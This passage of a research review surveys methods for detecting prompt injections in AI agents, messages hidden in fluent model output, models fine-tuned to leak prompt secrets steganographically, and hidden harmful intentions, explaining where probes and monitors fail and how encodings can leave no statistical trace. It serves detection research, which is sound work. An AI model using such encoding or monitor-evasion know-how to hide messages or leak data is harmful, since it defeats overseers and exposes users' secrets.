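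Fomin's probe still did better than several text detectors on datasets it had not seen. It caught 53.1% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 3.7%, while LlamaGuard caught 27.4% with a false positive rate of 3.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the text directly, its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% depending on how its instructions were worded. With the best practical wording, it caught 46.0% of indirect injections, while the probe caught 68.2% at the same false positive rate. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge the text.

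### Length, position and a banner of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that controls a web browser by looking at screenshots. They placed instructions in banners on the page, and a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected them with an AUROC of 0.998. To find out what the probe had learned, they made other banners in the same place, font and colour and scored them with the unchanged probe.

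| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious order | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, so its near-perfect score mostly reflected whether a banner with text was present. The score of 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on five harmless instructions and 20 test cases. The gibberish also kept the attacks' punctuation and capital letters, which the probe may have learned to detect.

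When Li, Fan and Zhuang planted instructions in the page's underlying text or in tool results, the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. A logistic regression reached 1.000 in both cases using four numbers: the current step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is enough to identify every attack, because it is positive for all attacks and zero for all clean prompts. A monitor in real use would have no clean version to compare with, so the regression isn't a usable detector and its perfect score is the result of a flaw in the test.

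Kale and Vishwanath avoided that problem by using seven numbers that a real monitor would have. Four describe the position in the conversation, and three are text lengths. On six agents in AgentDojo, these numbers alone gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, although they don't measure what any text means. Probes trained with Dong and colleagues' method scored 0.97 to 1.00.

Testing on unfamiliar applications does not expose the problem, because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text in every application, so Dong and colleagues' high scores in new settings don't rule it out. Their finding about the 634 turns is unaffected, because all of those turns followed an injection.

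A stricter test compares each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. Kale and Vishwanath also used look-alikes, which keep the attack's formatting but contain a harmless notice. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. After the researchers added such examples to the training data and changed the classifier, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. The AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean twins rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier alone, and to 0.98 with the added examples as well.

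Gupta and Tembey's harmless documents only partly meet this standard. They use the same template as the attacks but differ in subject and length, and the study does not include a detector that uses only the text.

Kale and Vishwanath tested a TF-IDF classifier that reads only the latest tool result. Trained with the same added examples, it flagged 4% of the look-alikes and separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe. It was worse than the probe at detecting orders without the usual formatting. In new applications, with thresholds carried over from the old ones, it flagged only 38% of successful attacks, while the probe flagged 82%. When the researchers reset both thresholds using normal traffic from the new application, the classifier flagged 87% and the probe 74%. AgentDojo's attacks use only six templates, which may make the classifier's task easier than it would be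 in practice.

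## Messages encoded in fluent text

Two people who share a code can hide a message in ordinary prose. The sender chooses between equally good wordings, such as "glad" or "pleased", and these choices carry the message. This technique, called steganography, conceals the existence of a message, whereas encryption conceals only its content. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) showed that a language model can hide a meaningful text inside a different, plausible text of the same length.

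Messages encoded in fluent text are the hardest case for a surface detector. A secret scanner finds no random string in them. Moderators can learn the coded expressions people use on social media, but in these texts any ordinary word can carry part of the message, and the word's usual meaning doesn't indicate what it carries.

### Why fluency may reveal nothing

Text-based detectors often look for wording that is slightly less natural than usual. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

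perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 2.5. If the code forces the writer to replace the middle token with one that has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises to 4.3.

How much this helps depends on the code. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a detector built mostly on such statistics. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one kind of hidden message and 0.73 on another. With a threshold that flagged only one of 104 clean replies, it caught 51 of 104 messages of the first kind and one of 104 of the second kind.

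Some methods leave no statistical trace at all. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of word probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ q log(q/p),

where p is the probability of a word in normal writing and q its probability in writing with a hidden message. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, list four methods that keep it at zero for every word. A detector that compares such texts with the same model's ordinary output has no difference to find, however many texts it reads. The survey also covers 60 detection methods, but it lists only five as suitable for use with large language models.

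*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies a different situation, in which the model itself is compromised. An organisation with sensitive data downloads an open-weight model and runs it on isolated servers, without knowing that an attacker has fine-tuned the model to encode secrets from its prompts in fluent replies. If the organisation publishes those replies, the attacker can use a key to decode the secrets.

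Fine-tuning of this kind changes the model's word probabilities, but so does harmless fine-tuning, and the change can be small. Suppose the model gives its first choice of word a probability of 0.5 and its second choice 0.3, and the code requires the second. The smallest change that makes the two equally likely gives each a probability of about 0.40, for a KL divergence of only 0.026. Westphal and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning causes much larger shifts.

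This example assumes the required word is already the model's second choice. If its probability were 0.001 and the other probabilities were almost unchanged, the smallest possible divergence would be about 1.03, or 40 times as much. A code that packs more information into each word needs unlikely words more often, so the example doesn't show that large payloads are always invisible. In the actual tests, perplexity and KL divergence rose noticeably but mostly stayed within the range the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. One of the two smaller models, Ministral, became clearly less coherent when the researchers retrained all its weights.

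To use either measure, an outside observer also needs a standard of normal writing for comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no such standard is available for language models' written reasoning, where a model might also hide information.

### Reading the secret from late layers

Westphal and colleagues therefore looked for the secret in the activations. They put 1,000 random four-letter secrets into simple prompts, such as a request for a short story, and recorded activations from four layers while the model wrote 32 tokens. The prompts were unlike those used in fine-tuning. They did this for the fine-tuned and unmodified versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral.

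To train their first probe, the defender must know the encoding, which turns each secret into 32 bits. For each layer, they trained 32 logistic regressions, each predicting one bit from the activation at one token. They used 800 of the secrets for training and 200 for testing. In the middle layers, accuracy was similar for the fine-tuned and unmodified models. At the last layer, it reached 95% to 100% on the fine-tuned models with all but one of the encodings, compared with about 60% on the unmodified models. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the unmodified models may be above that because their prompts also contain the secret, or because some bits have one value more often than the other.

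The bits probably become readable late because the last activation determines the next token, and the fine-tuned model has to pick a token that fits the code. But a defender who knows the whole code gains almost nothing from the probe, because they can decode the reply directly. The researchers also fine-tuned 16 model versions on a mixture of encoded replies and ordinary tasks. The probe recovered at least 96% of the bits in 15 of them. Decoding the words, on somewhat different prompts, recovered about 95% to 99% of the bits, also in 15 of the 16.

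The second probe is more useful because it doesn't require the code. It joins the activations from all 32 tokens, compresses them into a vector x of at most 256 numbers, and predicts a vector y that represents the letters of the secret. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights W that minimise

Σ ‖y − Wx‖² + α‖W‖².

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise 800 examples. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and the true vector. It was 0.51 for one Llama version and 0.18 for the unmodified model. Westphal and colleagues report that this probe detected the fine-tuning with every encoding, although the gap was less clear for the fully retrained Ministral.

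They then scrambled the encoded bits so that even someone with the key could not recover the secret from a reply. This tested whether the probe works only when the text can be decoded. The table gives the cosine similarities for one of the two scrambled encodings.

| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned through small added weights | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
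| Ministral | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The probe scored higher on the fine-tuned model than on the unmodified model in three of the four cases. The bit-by-bit probe detected the fine-tuning in only three of the eight cases across the two scrambled encodings.

This control is weaker than it looks as evidence that the activations reveal more than the words. The scrambled bits still depend on the secret, so the wording of the replies does too. A regression trained on the words of the same 800 replies might recover part of the secret, but the researchers didn't run one. They did train text classifiers to work out the bits and then the secret. The classifiers recovered everything from an older encoding but less from the new ones.

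The gap between the fine-tuned models and the unmodified model could also arise because the fine-tuned models attend more to the part of the prompt that contains the secret. They had trained on many thousands of prompts with a secret in the same format. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a secret in the context can stay readable in a model's activations even while the model does unrelated work. Testing a third model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with ordinary replies, would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden encoding.

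### Which texts the probe can check

The probe needs the activations of the model that wrote the text, recorded while it was writing. A hospital that has downloaded a model can record them, and it can also plant its own secrets to get training labels. Someone who finds a suspicious review online can't do either. They could run the review through another model, but nothing in the study suggests that the second model's activations would contain the trace, so the probe is of little use for a text of unknown origin.

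Even the hospital has to guess what triggers the leak. The models in the study encoded a four-letter string that the prompt labelled as a secret or key. If a compromised model reacted only to patients' names, tests with such strings could miss it.

A negative result is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because attackers can train models to make such probes fail. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) demonstrated this on five models and restored detection with a purpose-built set of test data.

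### Looking for the writer's purpose

A text can also reflect a hidden purpose without containing an encoded message. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether such a purpose can be detected from the text alone. Amram told Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and that it should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier.

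Amram removed answers that contained words such as "secret" or "revenge", and a language model removed any that seemed harmful or odd. The remaining answers look ordinary. One advises talking privately to a group member who does too little work. In separate tests where harm would have been easy, the model with the secret prompt gave harmful answers no more often than the model without it.

To detect the difference, Amram used a base model, meaning one without post-training. The base model receives a one-paragraph description of an assistant, a question and an answer. Amram measures how probable the answer is under two descriptions, one of an assistant that secretly wants to cause harm and one of an ordinary assistant. The score of an answer x to a question q is

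Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q).

If one token has a probability of 0.5 under the first description and 0.4 under the second, and all other tokens are equally likely under both, the score is ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. A positive score favours the secret purpose. The method uses only the base model's probabilities for the words, so it needs no activations or labelled examples.

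A single answer gives little evidence, with an AUROC of 0.62. Amram therefore added up the scores of several answers to different questions. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC for k answers is

Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(AUROC for one answer)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 30 answers this predicts 0.95, and Amram measured 0.94. Adjusting for the length of the answers lowered this only to 0.93.

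For comparison, Amram used prompted classifiers, which saw both possible system prompts and one answer and had to pick the prompt that produced it. Amram asked in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second option, and added up the results over the same 30 answers. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, scored 0.48. Olmo 3, which had written the answers, scored 0.36, so it tended to pick the wrong prompt. A current model might do better, but Olmo 3's result can't be due to a lack of information in the text, because the separation was perfect when Amram used Olmo 3's word probabilities under the real prompts instead of asking it.

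Earlier comparisons found the same kind of gap between what a model represents and what it answers. Here, however, the better detector also works from the text alone and doesn't need a model related to the one that wrote it. The base model of Qwen 2.5, from another company, reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers.

It is not clear which features of the text carry the signal. In a related test, Amram told the model that it loved owls and should let this show in its answers. Amram then removed every answer that mentioned animals, and 56% of the rest used "I", compared with 4% of normal answers. The study did not include a bag-of-words classifier trained on labelled answers, which could use such a difference and might find subtler ones in the answers with a secret purpose.

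### When the description is vague

The method works best when the description closely matches the real hidden prompt, which an auditor will rarely know, so Amram tried vaguer descriptions. The longer one said that the assistant had a hidden intention but behaved well because it had no opportunity to act on it. The shorter one was just "The assistant has a hidden intention." Each AUROC in the table measures how well the method separates 30 answers from answers written without a special prompt. In the Qwen columns, Qwen models both wrote and scored the answers.

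| Description | Secret wish to harm, Olmo | Secret wish to harm, Qwen | Open love of owls, Olmo | Open love of owls, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly wants to harm the user | 0.95 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Hidden intention, longer version | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Hidden intention, minimal version | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the minimal description, the result for the secret wish to harm falls to 0.74 on Olmo and to about chance on Qwen. The longer description seems to work as well as the specific one, but it also flags the owl-lover, whose prompt contained nothing secret. Amram concludes that a general description mostly detects that the model had some special prompt. Many companies give their assistants a system prompt for harmless reasons, so an auditor who relied on the longer description could flag all of those assistants.

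Naming the kind of intention helped only partly. Amram compared "hidden harmful intention" with "hidden benevolent intention" to distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to become the user's closest friend. These general descriptions scored 0.56 to 0.61 on Olmo and 0.79 to 0.88 on Qwen, while descriptions of the exact wishes scored 0.89 on Olmo and 0.99 on Qwen.

Even with the right description, the score is hard to interpret on its own. Amram found that scores in this comparison overstate the evidence about fivefold. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, a score of 5 means a roughly 70% probability of a secret wish to harm, rather than the 99% it would mean as a true log-likelihood ratio. An auditor can correct for the overstatement by giving the audited model each of the two prompts and scoring its answers, but corrections derived from another model or another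 pair of descriptions were unreliable.

All the hidden purposes in these tests came from a system prompt. Amram did not test purposes that a model acquired in training, which might affect its wording differently. The method also needs about 30 answers from the same source to reach its best results, so a single letter or post would remain hard to judge.
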